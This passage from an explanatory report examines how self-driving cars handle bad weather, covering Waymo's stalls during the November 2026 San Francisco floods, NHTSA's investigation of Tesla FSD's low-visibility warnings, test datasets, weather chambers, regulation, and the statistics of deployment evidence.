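The San Francisco floods of 18 November caused the opposite problem, with cars stopping where they blocked traffic. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that halted in front of water spouting from manholes at about 10:20 in the morning and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Several Waymo cars had apparently stalled on the same street. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported spending an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times, and no longer being able to reach Waymo's support staff.

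Stopping was probably the safest choice for the people in each car, but it made the traffic worse. It's unclear whether the cars misjudged the water's depth or judged it correctly and had no way round. The April restrictions may not have helped, since they concerned faster roads.

Shortly after 11, Waymo's app notified riders that the company had paused its service. Waymo told Focal News, in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), that it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping completely, but cars were still getting stuck about 40 minutes before the notice. Waymo acted earlier ahead of the next storm, pausing its San Francisco service at 4 am on 23 November with no end date, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines*. The pause was prompted by a forecast of heavy rain and king tides, which are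 unusually high tides, according to St. Clair (2026) in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*.

### The investigation into Tesla's warnings

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024, initially over four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), published when the first stage ended on 18 March 2026, lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the person at the wheel remains responsible, and the findings don't apply directly to Tesla's robotaxis.

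The alleged defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system alerted the driver only immediately before the crash or did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, which include fog and dust. Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

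Tesla began to develop an update to the warning system in June 2024 and concluded that it might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. In the opening document, NHTSA lists six more incidents to examine and estimates that the engineering analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, appears to be the latest published step. In it, NHTSA asks Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and requests measures of severity, such as fog density, where Tesla has them. NHTSA also asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting an alert. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves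 Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

Nine crashes don't give a crash rate without mileage. The letter requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, but a rate for fog or glare would also require the mileage driven in those conditions. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA believes that limitations Tesla described in its data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The case therefore can't show how much safer the same cars would have been with radar.

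### Would a public test have covered these conditions?

No public dataset or corruption suite described so far would have tested the decisions that went wrong in the floods. A few suites simulate puddles or wet ground, but a shallow puddle and a flooded street can look alike, so a useful flood test would need water depth as ground truth. The 19 Cityscapes classes, which ACDC and MUSES also use, don't include water. If annotators labelled a flooded street as road, a model that did the same would be scored as correct.

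Public datasets cover glare better than airborne dust. Testing a detector on the images in X-CAR, WildDash2 and DriveWeather could have shown that it tends to miss vehicles against a low sun. Dust is harder to test because ACDC, MUSES, X-CAR, MultiCorrupt and DriveWeather have no category for it.

A test made of single images can't measure whether a warning comes in time. A tester needs video in which visibility gradually gets worse, along with the true position of the vehicle ahead. K-Radar's nine sequences with a completely blocked camera view come close to this. A tester could run a system on them and record whether it reports that its camera has failed. Simulated fog that thickens over a clear video would allow the same test at any chosen visibility, as long as the fog changes smoothly from frame to frame.

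### Weather chambers and tunnels

Weather chambers and rain or fog tunnels provide a third kind of evidence by surrounding real sensors, and sometimes a whole car, with artificial weather. Water collects on the glass, and the camera and lidar respond as they would on the road. The tester knows exactly where every object is and can repeat a run with one change, such as switching off the cleaning system. To check a warning system like Tesla's, a team could thicken the fog step by step and record the visibility when the detector loses a target and when the driver gets an alert.

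The main limit of a test chamber is its size. Sezgin and colleagues had only 20 metres between their sensors and the car, a distance that a vehicle at 50 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds. Denser fog can only partly imitate a longer distance. A car 100 metres away in fog with a visibility of 150 metres keeps 14 percent of its contrast. In a 20-metre hall, a visibility of 30 metres has the same effect on contrast, but the car looks five times as large in the image. The fog near the lidar is also five times as dense and returns a much stronger false echo. The test may therefore be too easy for the camera and too hard for the lidar.

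Artificial rain has a similar problem. A large raindrop falls at about 9 metres per second and must fall several metres to reach that speed, so drops from low nozzles often fall too slowly. Slower drops stay in the air longer, so at half the natural speed, the same rainfall rate puts twice as much water between the sensor and its target. The nominal setting can also be wrong, as in the outdoor field that Xia and colleagues describe.

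Chambers also lack traffic, spray from other vehicles and changes in the road surface. Targets get wetter during a test, which changes how they reflect light. Chambers are best for comparing sensors, fitting simulations and finding the conditions in which a sensor fails, but they can't show how often a vehicle will meet those conditions.

### What the rules require

In the European Union and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, an authority must approve an automated driving system before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users. The system must also be able to respond when conditions shorten this range, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

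EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain, including its weather limits, and the vehicle has to recognise when it reaches them. Simulation can count as evidence if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. The regulation names five properties to assess, which also appear in UN guidelines:

- capability, meaning what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it;
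- accuracy, meaning how well it reproduces real data;
- correctness, meaning how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability, meaning the training and procedures that its users need;
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits this system and its operational design domain.

A manufacturer would have trouble showing that a standard corruption suite is accurate and fit for purpose. A correlation across models, like the one Agnihotri and colleagues found, doesn't show that simulated fog reproduces what one vehicle's sensors record. The manufacturer would need real data from those sensors, recorded on the road or in a chamber, and a stated tolerance for the difference between real and simulated data. S2R-Bench's 30 percent limit isn't a good model for that tolerance because it applies to comparisons between different scenes.

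In January 2026, the responsible UN working party agreed on draft rules for automated driving systems in general. The rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. They also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after deployment. None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians in fog, so the manufacturer has to propose limits and defend them.

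In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA mostly acts when a defect appears. In the San Antonio case, for example, Waymo decided which weather conditions its cars could handle, narrowed them within a day of the failure, and reported the change to NHTSA about two weeks later.

States can set their own limits. California requires a permit for driverless service, and companies must describe their operational design domain when they apply. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can then narrow what the permit allows. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 because the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*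 that Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. The department could presumably restrict driving in fog or heavy rain in the same way, though this ban was unrelated to weather.

### Restrict first, or learn by deploying?

One argument for keeping vehicles out of bad weather until there is more evidence is that hundreds of cars with the same software may make the same mistake within an hour of a storm, whereas human drivers make different ones. The passenger who couldn't reach Waymo's support staff suspected that too many people were calling at once. Restrictions can also take effect quickly, as they did in San Antonio, while a software fix may take months.

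However, a fleet that avoids bad weather never gathers evidence about driving in it. Datasets and chambers wouldn't have revealed an overloaded support line. Restrictions are also crude, since a forecast covers a whole district while flooding may affect only a few streets. Waymo paused its service throughout the Bay Area on 18 November, and some of its passengers presumably drove themselves through the storm instead. Nobody has measured how the cars would have compared with those drivers, so it is unclear whether the pause made anyone safer.

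Deployment provides less evidence about rarer weather. If a fleet drives N kilometres without a serious crash, the 95 percent upper limit on its crash rate is about 3 / N. Showing that the rate in snow is below one per million kilometres would take about 3 million kilometres of snowy driving without a serious crash. A large fleet in Detroit, Denver and Toronto might do that in a few winters.

If thick fog makes up 0.01 percent of driving, accumulating 3 million kilometres in it would require 30 billion kilometres in total. Waymo reports over 450 million driverless kilometres, which at the same rate would include about 45,000 in thick fog. Even if no serious crashes occurred over that distance, this would only rule out a rate higher than one per 15,000 kilometres. Deployment can't show how safe driving in thick fog is any time soon, so the case for it has to rest mainly on detection distances,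 chamber tests and low speeds.

For more common weather, an operator can widen the limits gradually. It might start with trained drivers at the wheel, then allow driverless trips at reduced speed when visibility is above 500 metres, and lower that visibility limit once the cars have reliably detected pedestrians at more than their stopping distance. The cars would have to measure visibility as they drive, and the operator would have to record near misses as carefully as crashes. Running a large fleet doesn't automatically produce this evidence; Tesla's crash data, for example, are incomplete.
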